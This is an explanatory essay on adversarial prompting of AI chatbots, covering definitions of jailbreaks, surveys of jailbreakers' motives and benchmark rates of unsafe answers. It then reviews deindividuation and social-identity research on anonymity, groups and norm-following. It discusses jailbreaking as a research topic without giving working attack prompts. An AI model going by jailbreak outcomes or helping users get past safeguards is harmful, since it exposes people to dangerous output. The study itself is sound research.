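# How anonymity and group context shape escalation in adversarial prompting of AI systems

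## What do anonymity, group context and escalation mean when people prompt an AI?

Adversarial prompting means wording requests to an AI system to get output that its developers want it to refuse. Some people do it alone in a private chat. Others do it on forums where members swap prompts and compare results, or in public replies on social media, where strangers can watch. Their aims range from play to deliberate harm. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether anonymity and groups weaken people's restraint. In adversarial prompting, these conditions may lead a person from harmless requests to harmful ones, or they may mostly attract people who already wanted harmful output.

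The two possibilities can produce identical figures, as a calculation below shows. The terms "anonymous" and "in a group" each cover several situations, which may affect people differently.

### Refusals and jailbreaks

A prompt is anything a user submits to an AI system, such as a question or an image. A refusal is the system declining to do what the user asks. The Star's *Jailbreaking AI chatbots is tech's new pastime* (2023) gives the example of a request for lock-picking instructions, which ChatGPT turned down because lock-picking is illegal and could be misused. OpenAI (2025) stated the general rule, in guidelines it has since revised, that the model obeys users and developers unless an instruction falls into a category that calls for refusal or extra caution.

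Many refusals are no longer all or nothing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method, used for GPT-5, that scores the model's answer instead of having the model judge the user's intent. The method penalizes unsafe output in proportion to its severity and rewards whatever help remains possible, so the user may get a partial answer with the usable details left out. This complicates research on users, because a chat log with few flat refusals may still contain many requests that the system did not fully grant.

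A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, intended to make a model drop its restrictions. Published definitions differ on whether the prompts must seek harmful content. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as a prompt crafted to get past safeguards and draw out what the system would normally refuse. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is narrower and requires that the prompts aim at harmful content, such as instructions for building weapons. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) is broader and counts any attempt to overcome a system's built-in limitations. One of its survey respondents had pressed a chatbot for help with a book that contained a gory scene. That attempt fits the broad definition but hardly fits the narrow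 one, so a count of "jailbreakers" depends heavily on the definition the researcher picked.

A jailbreak is also different from a harmful request. The novelist tried to get around a refusal without asking for anything dangerous, while someone else may ask for something dangerous in plain words and sometimes get it. When Maple and colleagues gave hazardous prompts to eight downloadable models, 11.08% of the responses broke the benchmark's safety standard without a jailbreak, and 18.65% did after the researchers applied known jailbreak techniques. These rates don't reflect everyday use, because the team chose prompts that at least two models had answered unsafely in an earlier screening. The benchmark has separate scales for the hazard in a request and the method of asking, and the same distinction is useful for describing people. A user who rewords one mild request twenty times is becoming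 more persistent without asking for anything more harmful.

### Why people try

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) is the earliest careful study of people's motives for trying to break language models. The researchers interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, starting with those most active in online discussions of how to break the models. The interviewees talked mostly about curiosity, fun and finding the models' limits, and some hoped to make the models safer. The researchers called the activity "red teaming", a military and security term for attacking a system on its owners' behalf to find its weaknesses, and defined it as non-malicious.

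That absence is partly due to the study's method. The team recruited people who shared their results openly, and they acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess to a crime in an interview. The interviews do establish that harmless motives are common among practitioners who share their work openly. Professionals can have even more mundane reasons. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports on researchers who came to the work through competitions, or because they had to check models against the European Union's AI Act.

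Ordinary users report similar reasons, and the evidence on them has the same gap. Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 British adults in mid-2024 who used a chatbot at least weekly. Roughly 28% said they had tried to make it produce something it had refused. Entertainment (121 people), exploring the system's limits (129) and seeking specific information (120) were about equally common reasons, and some people gave more than one. The listed reasons did not include a wish to do harm, though, and people seeking specific information could have wanted it for harmful or harmless purposes.

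A person's motive does not determine the outcome. Inie and colleagues recall a worm that brought down much of the early internet in 1988, though its creator had released it to see whether it could be done. The *International AI Safety Report* applies the term "malicious use" only to using a system to cause harm intentionally. By that standard, a curious person who extracts something dangerous and posts it publicly has not used the system maliciously, but readers of the post may still use it to cause harm intentionally.

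### Anonymous to whom?

In *What's in a Name?*, the sociologist Marx (1999) points out that anonymity requires an audience of at least one person. A hermit nobody knows about is alone rather than anonymous. So we can't say whether a user is anonymous without specifying to whom.

Suppose a man pays for a chatbot subscription by credit card, in his legal name. He also posts on a jailbreak forum under a pseudonym, a lasting name that carries a reputation but that nobody has publicly linked to his legal identity.

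The company that runs the chatbot has his name and card details, and may well have stored every prompt he has typed, so he lacks provider anonymity. He does have peer anonymity, because the other forum members don't know who he is. Most writing about "anonymous" jailbreakers refers to peer anonymity.

Some requests also have a target, the person the output is about or would hurt. Suppose a user asks for non-consensual sexual imagery (sexualized AI images or video of a real person made without that person's consent) of a colleague. She may see the picture without ever learning who made it. He is then anonymous to her, although the provider could identify him in seconds. He is only partly anonymous to the police, who don't know who he is but could find out with a court order for the provider's records.

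Marx's seven kinds of identity knowledge help describe what each party knows about a person. Someone may be known by legal name; by an address or other means of reaching them; by a pseudonym that an intermediary can trace to them; by a pseudonym that nobody can ordinarily trace; by a recognizable pattern of behavior; by social category, such as age or occupation; or by a token of eligibility, such as a password or a ticket. The forum members know the man's pseudonym and probably his style. The forum's operator may also have his email address. *To Be Or Not To Be On The Internet* similarly argues for treating online anonymity as having several layers, rather than as something a person either has or lacks.

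Using a pseudonym is different from having no name at all. Palme notes in *Anonymity on the Internet* that a pseudonym lets readers recognize that several messages come from one author, and that two people can correspond at length without either learning the other's real name. A forum member with a pseudonym therefore has something to lose. Other members can admire him, mock him or throw him out, and he will care about that even though none of them know who he is. Someone who uses a new name for every post doesn't face those pressures. Palme also notes that a pseudonym can make it harder to stay hidden, because readers can combine information from many messages.

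People can be more or less anonymous than they feel. If a user pastes a conversation into a forum thread under a pseudonym, the provider could search its records for the same words and connect the pseudonym to the user's credit card. The user may never have thought of that. Because people act on what they believe about their situation, a study can misjudge the effect of anonymity if it records only the technical facts or only asks people how anonymous they feel.

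A user at the far end downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and runs it on a home computer, so no company receives the prompts. In Marx's terms, this person is closer to the hermit than to the masked stranger. No provider would be able to impose identity-linked access, which requires users to prove who they are, or some fact about themselves such as age, before they can use an AI system.

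### Audience, co-presence and group identity

"Group context" covers three conditions that can occur separately. A person has an audience when others can see what they ask for or what they get. Co-presence means acting alongside others who are doing the same thing, whether or not anyone is looking. Group identity means thinking of oneself as a member of the group, such as a forum regular rather than just a visitor.

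Psychologists have long distinguished being watched from acting alongside others. Norman Triplett noticed that cyclists rode faster against other cyclists than they did alone, and researchers treat that effect as separate from the effect of spectators. Group identity can affect people without an audience or company. Our subscriber, typing alone at two in the morning with no intention of posting the result, may still ask for the sort of thing that "people like us" ask for. A journalist who reads the same forum and tries out prompts while others do has co-presence but no sense of belonging.

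The conditions usually occur together. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed took ideas from each other's prompts, posted their own and were careful about credit. One, who had collected examples in a widely shared post, insisted that most of it was other people's work. A newcomer to such a group gains an audience, companions and perhaps a new way of describing themselves within the same week, so an observer who sees the newcomer's requests change cannot tell which of these caused the change.

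The theories differ on how anonymity and groups affect behavior. Deindividuation, a proposed state of reduced self-awareness in groups, would weaken people's ordinary restraint. The social identity model of deindividuation effects (SIDE) holds that anonymity can make people follow the norms of a group they identify with, so an anonymous member of a considerate group would become more considerate. Online disinhibition is a looser term for saying or doing things online that people would hold back in person, including unusual kindness as well as cruelty.

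### Escalation and selection

Escalation is a shift in one person's requests from harmless toward harmful. It can happen within one conversation, as when a user asks for a joke about office life, then a crueler one about a named colleague, then a message to frighten her. It can also happen across separate conversations, as when someone asks for rude limericks in the spring and, by autumn, for pictures of classmates undressed.

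Escalation within a single conversation is easy to misread. The user who ended with the threatening message may have drifted there, with each answer suggesting the next request. He may equally have wanted the message from the start and been slow to say so. The transcript is the same in both cases. A longer history helps somewhat, since few people hide a purpose behind months of harmless requests. But a person's life also changes over months, so the escalation may have had nothing to do with the chatbot or the forum.

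Selection is a rise in harmful requests that occurs because different people arrive or stay, without any individual changing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI service receives 1,000 requests in a month. Ordinary users send 900 of them, of which 1% (9 requests) are harmful. People who like testing limits send the other 100, of which 11% (11 requests) are harmful. In total, 20 of the 1,000 requests are harmful, or 2%.

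Then word spreads that the service is permissive, so more limit-testers sign up and some ordinary users leave. In a later month, the service again receives 1,000 requests, 600 from ordinary users and 400 from limit-testers. Each group makes harmful requests at the same rate as before, which gives 6 from ordinary users and 44 from limit-testers. The overall rate has risen from 2% to 5%, even though nobody is asking for anything worse than they did before.

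Escalation alone could also have produced the total of 50, if the mix of users had stayed the same while everyone's rate of harmful requests rose by three percentage points.

| | Ordinary users | Limit-testers | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 9 harmful of 900 (1%) | 11 of 100 (11%) | 20 of 1,000 (2%) |
| Later month, selection only | 6 of 600 (1%) | 44 of 400 (11%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
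| Later month, escalation only | 36 of 900 (4%) | 14 of 100 (14%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |

If limit-testers send a share *s* of all requests, the overall harmful rate is (1 − *s*) × 1% + *s* × 11%, or 1% + 10% × *s*. Moving *s* from 0.1 to 0.4 accounts for the whole rise. An analyst who has only the right-hand column cannot tell the two later months apart. To do so, the analyst needs records that follow the same people over time, or at least a reliable way of sorting users by what they were like beforehand.

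A shift in a community's norms, meaning what its members approve of or let pass, is a separate kind of change. For example, a forum whose moderators once deleted requests about real people might start to leave them up, and later to praise them. Norms can shift because existing members change their minds or because members with other views replace them. A norm shift can also set off either process, by emboldening existing members or attracting outsiders. What members applaud may change some time before any of them type different prompts into a chatbot.

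The causal question is whether the same person would have asked for the same thing if identified, or if alone. A study has to specify who can identify the person, since being known to the provider and being known to one's friends could have quite different effects. Nobody can observe one person in both conditions at once, but an experimenter can get close by assigning people to conditions at random, which spreads those who already wanted harmful output evenly between them. A one-time survey such as Grosse and Ebert's cannot do this, because it records who has tried to get around a refusal but not what those people were asking for a year earlier. Following the same accounts before and after their users join a forum is better, though still open to doubt, since someone who joins in March and asks for worse things in April may have joined because their interests had already changed.

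## Does anonymity in a group make people break rules?

Deindividuation theory holds that anonymity in a group weakens restraint. If the theory is right, a jailbreak forum could lead someone who hadn't wanted harmful output before to start asking for it. Psychologists tested the theory for decades before chatbots existed, and in many of the experiments the researchers decided who would be anonymous.

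### Conditions, inner state, behavior

The idea goes back to the French writer Gustave Le Bon, whose 1895 book on crowds described people losing their individual reason and reverting to animal instinct. Le Bon relied on impressions, and he openly meant to teach elites how to manage the masses, as Stott (2026) recounts in *Crowd psychology and the politics of co‐production*. The Italian lawyer Enrico Ferri used similar ideas in court to argue that rioters were not fully responsible for their actions.

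Leon Festinger, Albert Pepitone and Theodore Newcomb coined the term "deindividuation" in 1952. They proposed that people's inner restraints weaken when nobody in the group pays attention to them as individuals. To test this, they had groups of male students discuss their feelings toward their parents, then checked how well the members remembered who had said what. Groups that remembered this less well had tended to express more hostility toward their parents.

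This support is thin because the researchers had not assigned anyone to be anonymous, and a heated discussion could itself have made the speakers hard to remember. Diener, Beaman and colleagues (1976) also note in *Effects of Deindividuation Variables on Stealing Among Halloween Trick-or-Treaters* that the relationship appeared only in comparisons of whole groups. Stott makes the more basic objection that Festinger's team assumed anonymity loosens restraint and looked mainly at whether this drew groups together.

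In his 1969 version, Philip Zimbardo set out a fuller sequence. It starts with anonymity and the presence of a group, and physical arousal and a feeling that responsibility is spread across many people add to their effect. People then stop observing and judging themselves, and stop caring how others judge them. They ordinarily hold back because they expect to feel guilt, shame or fear afterwards, and once that expectation fades, they act on impulse.

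By 1980 Edward Diener had made attention central to the theory. He argued that people absorbed in what a group is doing have little attention left for themselves, so they don't compare their conduct with their own standards and instead react to their immediate surroundings.

A simpler explanation for much of this is that nobody can punish a person they can't identify. A masked thief may be thinking clearly and expect to get away with it. In the 1980s, Steven Prentice-Dunn and Ronald Rogers distinguished "accountability cues", such as anonymity, which affect whether people expect to answer for what they do, from "attentional cues", such as loud music or an absorbing group task, which draw attention away from the self. Either could lead to rule-breaking. But Spears and Postmes (2013) explain in *Group Identity, Social Influence and Collective Action Online* that only the loss of private self-awareness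 counted as deindividuation, because a person who merely feels safe from punishment is making a conscious choice. The theory therefore largely excluded anonymity, even though anonymity was the condition most closely associated with it.

The two explanations lead to different expectations about adversarial prompting. A user who thinks nobody will trace a request should become more careful when tracing becomes more likely. That change should have less effect on a user who has lost self-awareness, because he is hardly weighing consequences.

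### Hoods and electric shocks

Zimbardo tested his account on groups of four female students. Some wore hoods and oversized lab coats, and the experimenter never used their names. Others wore name tags. Each woman could then give what she believed were electric shocks to another woman, who was an actor. The hooded women held the shock button down for about twice as long on average. In *A personal journey from evil to heroism*, Zimbardo still attributes the result to how anonymous the hoods made people feel.

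Two of Zimbardo's other results went the opposite way. Diener and colleagues report that when women took part alone, the anonymous ones gave shorter shocks. When Zimbardo repeated the experiment with Belgian soldiers, the hooded men also gave shorter shocks than the identifiable ones. He suggested that uniforms had already deindividuated the soldiers, and that a strange hood made each man feel conspicuous and cut off from the others. This may be true, but he proposed it after seeing the result. Nobody can use the theory to predict what a hood will do if the hood can be said to make people anonymous when shocks get longer and conspicuous when they get shorter.

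The shocks are also an odd measure of rule-breaking because an experimenter had asked the women to give them. A long shock could mean cruelty or enthusiastic cooperation.

### Stealing at Halloween

Diener and colleagues avoided that problem by giving children something they could really steal. On Halloween night, 1,352 trick-or-treaters, from four-year-olds to pre-teens, visited 27 Seattle homes that the researchers had prepared. A woman greeted them, told each child to take one candy, and left the room. A bowl of candy bars and a bowl of pennies and nickels sat on a table, and an observer watched through a hidden peephole.

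At some homes, the woman asked the children for their names and addresses and repeated the answers aloud. At others, she did not try to identify them. At a further set of homes, she also announced that the smallest child in the group would be responsible if any extra candy went missing. The main analysis covered 1,039 children, excluding those who came with a parent or in crowds too large for the procedure. The table shows the share who took extra candy, money or both.

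| | Gave name and address | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 7.5% of 40 | 21.4% of 42 |
| In a group | 20.8% of 384 | 57.2% of 297 |
| First child in the group to reach the bowls | 23.1% of 130 | 57.7% of 104 |
| In a group, smallest child held responsible | 10.5% of 57 | 80.0% of 80 |

Most of the thefts were small. About two-thirds involved only candy, typically as much as a child's hand would hold.

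Anonymity raised the theft rate by 36 percentage points among children in groups and by 14 among children on their own, though so few came alone that the 14-point difference could have been chance. Diener and colleagues concluded that anonymity and groups strengthen each other's effects. But anonymity nearly tripled the theft rate in both settings, so the figures also fit a simpler explanation, that children are more tempted to steal in groups and anonymity multiplies temptation by about the same factor in either setting.

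Children often copied each other. When the first child at the bowls stole, at least one other child followed in 83.3% of the anonymous groups and 66.7% of the identified ones. When the first child took a single candy, everyone else usually did too. The first child also stole far more often than children who came alone, which copying cannot explain because the first child had nobody to copy.

The researchers randomly assigned homes to the anonymous or identified condition, but they didn't decide which children came in groups. Children who go out with friends may differ in age or boldness from those who go alone, so the effect of the group could partly be due to selection. The evidence for an effect of anonymity is therefore stronger. The statistical tests also treated the children as independent, which overstates the certainty of results from groups whose members were copying each other.

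In the homes with a scapegoat, the researchers had expected that blaming the smallest child would free the others to steal. This happened only when everyone was anonymous, including the scapegoat. When all the children had given their names, the theft rate was about half that of identified groups without a scapegoat. In a further variation, only the smallest child gave a name, and 27.3% of the 139 children in those groups stole, compared with 57.2% in anonymous groups without a scapegoat. Most of these children were hidden behind costumes and still held back, perhaps because a friend or a little brother would take the blame. Children who had lost their self-restraint would be unlikely to consider who would be blamed.

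The scapegoat groups have also led to misleading accounts of the study. *A practical test of the link between perceived identifiability and prosociality* (Seetahul and Greitemeyer, 2022) reports that the study found 10.5% of identifiable children and 80% of anonymous ones stole. Those figures come from the groups with a scapegoat. In ordinary groups, the rates were 20.8% and 57.2%.

In the study described in WGBH's *Behind a Halloween mask, even good kids can turn into candy thieves* (2012), ordinary children stole more in some circumstances than in others. Scott Fraser, one of the researchers, concluded more broadly that bad behavior depends on context, not character. But nearly four in five anonymous children who came alone took only what they had been offered, and one in five did so even in the most permissive condition. The study didn't measure the children's character beforehand, so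 it can't rule out that character determined which of them gave in.

### Robes and nurses' uniforms

Robert Johnson and Leslie Downing suspected that Zimbardo's hoods had done more than make participants anonymous, because they looked like Ku Klux Klan costumes. In 1979 they tested costume and anonymity separately in an experiment with 60 female students. Half wore robes resembling the Klan's and half wore nurses' uniforms, and in each group some women were identifiable and some were anonymous. Each woman chose how far to raise or lower the shock that a stranger would supposedly receive for mistakes, on a scale from −3 to +3.

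Women in the robes raised the shocks by an average of 0.76 when identifiable and 0.95 when anonymous, a difference too small to mean much. Anonymity had a clearer effect on women in nurses' uniforms, who lowered the shocks by an average of 0.35 when identifiable and 1.47 when anonymous.

This result is hard to reconcile with Zimbardo's account, in which anonymity releases antisocial impulses. Diener's later version fits better. If people who lose self-awareness react to the cues around them, a nurse's uniform could prompt care just as a robe could prompt harshness. The result would also fit if the women remained self-aware and behaved as they thought their costume required.

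Anonymity doesn't always make people kinder when the situation calls for kindness. In *Personal responsibility and altruism in children*, researchers asked 177 trick-or-treaters, in groups of two to five, to donate candy to children in hospital. The children gave more when the researchers made individuals responsible for the amount. Unlike the nurses, who gave up nothing by turning down a dial, the children had to give up candy, and they may have needed to think someone was keeping count.

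Some later writers have adjusted the definition of deindividuation to fit results like Johnson and Downing's. *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, which concerns how people's avatars affect their behavior, describes it as a state in which the norms of the situation replace a person's own. Le Bon, in contrast, thought that people in a crowd revert to instinct and follow no norms. Two researchers can therefore agree that deindividuation occurred but mean different things by it.

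### Sixty studies together

Because individual experiments gave conflicting results, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears pooled 60 independent studies in *Deindividuation and Antinormative Behavior* (1998). The studies manipulated conditions such as anonymity and group size, and measured behavior ranging from giving electric shocks to cheating. The mean correlation between these conditions and norm-breaking was about 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

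That correlation is small. If half of all participants broke a rule, it would mean that about 54.5% of anonymous participants did so, compared with 45.5% of identifiable ones. In the Halloween study, the best known in the field, the correlation among children in ordinary groups was about 0.37, so that study is a poor guide to the typical result.

Results also varied widely around the average, and Postmes and Spears looked for an explanation. They distinguished general norms, which most people in a society would endorse, from situational norms, which apply in a particular setting. Hurting a stranger breaks a general norm, but in a shock experiment the instructions and equipment suggest that participants are expected to give shocks. Situational norms predicted behavior better than general norms did. In a later summary, Spears and Postmes write that anonymity in groups increased conformity to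 situational norms but did not increase antisocial behavior in general.

The 60 studies offered little support for the inner state the theory proposes, because few measured it and those that did failed to find consistently that people lost self-awareness and broke norms as a result. Spears and Postmes report the same pattern in later research on people communicating by computer. Anonymity within a group didn't reduce people's private self-awareness, and if anything it made them more conscious of how they appeared to others. Neither kind of self-awareness was related to disinhibited behavior in the way the theory predicts. Seetahul and Greitemeyer do cite an experiment in which masks lowered self-awareness, but researchers have seldom found the full sequence the theory requires, in which anonymity reduces self-awareness and this leads people to break rules.

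Postmes and Spears had a stake in the result, because they had helped develop the SIDE model, the rival account based on group norms that the meta-analysis favored. Deciding what the local norm was in someone else's experiment also leaves room for judgment. Neither point helps the older theory much, because the small average effect doesn't depend on how anyone classified the norms.

### Are the experiments too tame?

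Defenders of the theory can reply that nobody has tested it properly. Le Bon was writing about revolutionary mobs, and no ethics committee would let a researcher create one. Four students in lab coats, or children with a bowl of candy, may never reach the state the theory describes, so the average effect would be weak even if the theory were true. This reply has some force, but the same reasoning would also rule out the theory's best evidence, Zimbardo's experiment with hooded women.

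The psychologist Leon Mann studied real crowds by searching newspapers from 1964 through 1979 for reports of apparent suicide attempts, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Cover Story*. A crowd had gathered in 21 cases, and in 10 of them onlookers jeered or urged the person to jump. Jeering was more common in large crowds and after dark, when individuals are hard to pick out.

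That pattern fits the theory, but a larger crowd is also more likely to include someone who would shout something cruel even when alone. If one person in 200 would do so (an invented figure), a crowd of 20 would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one such person, and a crowd of 300 would have a 78% chance. Others might join in after the first shout, as the children did after the first theft. We can't tell from a newspaper report which explanation is right. In about half of Mann's cases, the onlookers didn't jeer at all, though they were presumably strangers to one another too.

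When the pandemic made face masks common, Seetahul and Greitemeyer tested whether this mild anonymity makes people less helpful. They asked people in public places in Austria to fill in a survey of more than 100 questions and measured helpfulness by how many they answered. In the first study, of 398 people, those wearing masks answered an average of 18.7 questions and those without masks answered 16.3. In the second, of 5,308 people, the averages were 9.1 and 7.9. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the second study was large enough to rule out even a fairly small drop in helpfulness among mask wearers.

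The studies are good evidence that covering half of one's face doesn't make people selfish, but they provide little evidence about how a user behaves when he believes that nobody could ever find out who he is. The researchers concluded that there is no practical link between feeling identifiable and helping others, which is broader than their data support. Masks barely changed how identifiable people felt, with average ratings of 3.05 among wearers and 3.19 among the rest on a scale that ran up to 5. The researchers also didn't decide who wore a mask, and declining a survey is very different from stealing.

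### What survives

People who don't expect to answer for what they do are more likely to take something they want or to keep what they might have given away. This is the best-supported part of the theory, although Prentice-Dunn and Rogers placed it outside deindividuation proper. The Halloween thefts and the candy donations both fit this pattern, as does an experiment that Seetahul and Greitemeyer cite, in which people donated 84% less when nobody watched them or knew their names. This behavior doesn't require an altered state of mind, but the person must already find the forbidden thing at least somewhat tempting.

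Little evidence now supports the broader claim that anonymity in a group makes people lose their sense of self and act on antisocial impulses. Anonymity has only a small average effect on norm-breaking, and the women in nurses' uniforms became kinder when nobody could identify them. The behavior a setting encourages seems to matter more than anonymity itself. A person alone with a chatbot is most comparable to the trick-or-treaters who came alone, most of whom took one candy whether or not anyone knew their names.

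## When does anonymity make people follow their group more closely?

People in the deindividuation experiments often seemed to take their cues from the setting. According to the social identity model of deindividuation effects (SIDE), which Stephen Reicher, Russell Spears and Tom Postmes set out in 1995, many of those cues come from group membership. If the model is right, the effect of anonymity on a jailbreak forum depends largely on what the forum's members approve of.

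The model's name is misleading because its developers don't believe in a deindividuated state. They use "deindividuation" only as a label for the experimental results they want to explain.

### From personal to group identity

SIDE builds on work by Henri Tajfel, John Turner and their colleagues in the 1970s and 1980s. According to their social identity theory, part of a person's sense of self comes from belonging to groups. Turner's self-categorization theory adds that people shift between thinking of themselves as individuals and as group members. For example, a chemistry student thinks as an individual when she argues with her brother about the dishes, but she may start thinking as a chemist when a law student makes fun of chemists. Psychologists call an identity "salient" when it is active in this way. While her identity as a chemist is salient, she will judge what to do partly by what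 other chemists do.

This shift is called depersonalization and, despite the similar name, is nearly the opposite of deindividuation. Spears and Postmes explain that depersonalized people regulate their behavior by the group's standards, rather than regulating it less as deindividuated people do.

Anonymity makes people follow their group's norms more closely only if they already care about belonging to the group. Faces and personal details draw attention to the differences between members. When anonymity hides these details, the main thing members know about each other is that they belong to the same group, so their membership matters more to them.

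Reicher tested this in 1984 by dressing science students and social science students in overalls and hoods, much as Zimbardo had done. The hooded students conformed more to the norms of their own group than students in ordinary clothes did.

The same reasoning could explain group polarization, in which a group finishes a discussion with a more extreme view than its members held on average beforehand. Turner and Margaret Wetherell proposed that members conform to their idea of what is typical of "us", which includes whatever sets the group apart from other people. A group that starts out slightly bolder or more cautious than outsiders therefore moves further in that direction, whereas simple conformity should pull everyone toward the average.

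### Discussions by computer

In the 1980s, researchers often blamed insults and extreme decisions in computer discussions on the lack of social cues. Spears, Lea and Lee tested another explanation, group norms, in a 1990 experiment with 48 first-year psychology students. The students discussed a set of topics by computer after seeing psychology students' typical views on those topics. The researchers told some participants that they were interested in them as psychology students, and others that they were studying differences in personality. Some participants sat in separate rooms, and others faced each other in one laboratory.

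Students who sat alone and thought of themselves as psychology students moved furthest toward the group's typical view, while those who sat alone and thought of themselves as individuals moved away from it. Lea, Spears and colleagues add in *The InSIDE story* that the shift toward the typical view coincided with fewer messages and less discussion of the issues, so persuasive arguments are an unlikely cause. But the anonymous students were also physically alone, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of anonymity from those of isolation. The researchers had also told everyone what the typical view was, so some students may have guessed what was expected.

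Postmes, Spears and colleagues avoided both problems in *Social Influence in Computer-Mediated Communication* (2001). They put 75 students into 21 groups, with each student in a separate cubicle. The students first unscrambled sentences that contained words about efficiency in some groups and about helping people in others. This was meant to establish a norm without stating it, and no student noticed a link to the later tasks. After a short team game, each group spent 15 minutes discussing by computer how a hospital with too many patients should balance efficiency against personal care. Members of identifiable groups saw each other's photographs on the screen, while those in anonymous groups did not.

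Each student then privately wrote down a preferred solution. Raters scored the solutions from 1 to 5, giving higher scores to those that put more weight on efficiency.

| | Sentences about helping | Sentences about efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous groups | 2.51 | 3.70 |
| Identifiable groups | 3.75 | 2.98 |

The anonymous groups adopted whichever norm the researchers had introduced. The identifiable groups tended toward the opposite norm, though that difference could have been due to chance. SIDE can explain why photographs would weaken a norm's influence, but not why they would reverse it.

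In a second study, with 64 students in groups of four, two members of each group saw the efficiency sentences and the other two saw neutral ones. The anonymous groups again proposed more efficiency-minded solutions, scoring 3.43 against 2.56 for the identifiable groups. In the anonymous groups, the members who had seen neutral sentences used more efficiency words as the discussion went on, so they had apparently picked up the norm from the other two.

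The evidence about why this happened is weaker. In the second study, members of anonymous groups identified more strongly with their group, and this statistically accounted for much of the effect. But the first study found no reliable difference in identification. The students also rated their identification after the discussion, so agreeing with the others may have made them feel closer to the group. Neither study found that anonymity reduced self-awareness, the change that deindividuation theory depends on.

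These groups were also very different from a jailbreak forum. Even the "identifiable" students were known only by a photograph and a code such as A2. Neither norm required anyone to break a rule, and a student who talks more about costs because the others do might still refuse to join them in doing something harmful.

### Who can identify the person acting?

The experiments above concern the cognitive part of SIDE, which covers how anonymity among members affects their sense of who they are. The strategic part covers what people are willing to show a particular audience. A person may completely accept a group's norms and still hide this from an outsider who could punish them.

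Reicher and Levine studied this using the relationship between students and university staff. According to Spears and Postmes, they distinguished conduct that both groups tolerate, such as missing an occasional lecture, from conduct that only students tolerate, such as copying from a friend's essay. Neither group accepted cheating in an exam. In *Deindividuation, power relations between groups and the expression of social identity*, Reicher and Levine (1994) found that students were less willing to endorse things like copying when staff could identify them, but did not endorse things like exam cheating even when staff could not. This does not fit well with the idea that anonymity removes restraint in general, although endorsing something on a questionnaire is easier than doing it.

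A companion experiment with 102 physical education students gave a less clear result. Reicher and Levine report in *On the consequences of deindividuation manipulations for the strategic communication of the self* (1994) that students whose tutors could identify them expressed typical student views more strongly when punishment was unlikely, perhaps to show that they were genuine members of the group. They expressed punishable views less strongly, as predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that a powerful outsider suppresses behavior is therefore mixed. This is the part of the model most relevant to an AI company, which can close a user's account.

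People can also follow their group more closely when its other members can see them. *More on deindividuation, power relations between groups* (1998) reports an experiment in which students who were visible to fellow students endorsed more behavior that students accept but staff don't. Spears and Postmes describe a later experiment in which students also supported more of this behavior when they could message each other by computer and find out how much backing they had.

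*Another SIDE of CMC*, by Douglas and McGarty, reports a similar pattern in hostile messages. In one experiment, people who opposed racist groups replied to a message from a "white-power" supporter. When the supporter was anonymous, participants whose names and locations were visible to their own side described the supporter's group in more stereotyped terms than unnamed participants did. Being identifiable to the other side made no difference in a separate experiment. In a later study, identifiable participants were especially likely to deny writing what their audience wanted to read.

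When a user pays for a chatbot by credit card and posts on a jailbreak forum under a pseudonym, the provider can punish him and forum members can recognize his pseudonym. The threat of punishment should discourage prompts that might get him banned, but being recognizable on the forum should encourage prompts its members admire.

Anonymity can also have opposing effects within a single group. Lea and colleagues had strangers make a group decision by text, and showed members' full names beside their messages in only some of the groups. Removing the names made people feel less answerable to the group. It also made them feel more like members, which made them feel more answerable and gave them a stronger sense of duty to go along with the others. Feeling like a member and feeling this duty both predicted agreement with the group, while feeling answerable had no direct effect on agreement.

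### How large is the effect?

In *The Effect of Anonymity on Conformity to Group Norms in Online Contexts*, Huang and Li (2016) pooled 23 results from the 13 usable journal articles they found, with a combined sample of 2,042. The average correlation between anonymity and conformity was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.24). If half of all participants conformed, a correlation of this size would mean that about 58% of the anonymous ones did, compared with 42% of the identifiable ones.

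Individual results ranged from −0.41, where anonymity reduced conformity, to 0.76. Chance differences between samples accounted for only about a quarter of this variation, so Huang and Li looked for features of the studies that might explain the rest.

| What differed between studies | Results | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity meant no pictures or video of the others | 13 | 0.33 | 0.18 to 0.48 |
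| Anonymity meant sitting in separate rooms | 4 | 0.05 | −0.19 to 0.29 |
| Anonymity meant no personal details about the others | 6 | 0.04 | −0.04 to 0.12 |
| Participants knew of a rival or contrasting group | 8 | 0.22 | 0.04 to 0.40 |
| Participants knew of no such group | 13 | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.18 |

Hiding faces had by far the clearest effect. Putting people in separate rooms, as the 1990 experiment did, has had almost no effect on average, though four results are too few to be sure. SIDE predicts that people conform more when they are aware of another group, because their own group then means more to them. The averages fit this prediction, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference may not be real.

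The true effect may be smaller than 0.16. Huang and Li included only published articles, and they warn that journals favor studies that find an effect. Spears or Postmes co-wrote four of the 13 articles, and the largest correlation comes from the first hospital experiment.

A 2005 experiment by Postmes, Spears and two colleagues suggests another reason why results vary. Anonymity increased conformity in groups that started with a ready-made identity, but reduced it in groups whose members had built a shared identity from their own contributions. A forum with well-known regulars, each with a recognizable style, may be more like the second kind of group, so hiding who wrote what could make its members follow the group less closely.

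All three types of anonymity in the table concern what participants know about each other. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't estimate what happens when the company running a system knows who its users are.

### The same user in different communities

If people follow the norms of whichever group is salient, one person should behave differently in different communities. In *Investigating toxicity changes of cross-community redditors from 2 billion posts and comments*, Almerekhi, Kwak and Jansen (2022) looked for this on Reddit, a site divided into thousands of topic-based forums. They collected posts and comments written by 577,835 posters and 890,913 commenters between 2005 and 2020, and trained a classifier to label each one as toxic (for example, insulting, threatening or vulgar) or not. By their count, 81.67% of commenters and 30.68% of posters changed in toxicity. They concluded that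 users adapt to each community's norms.

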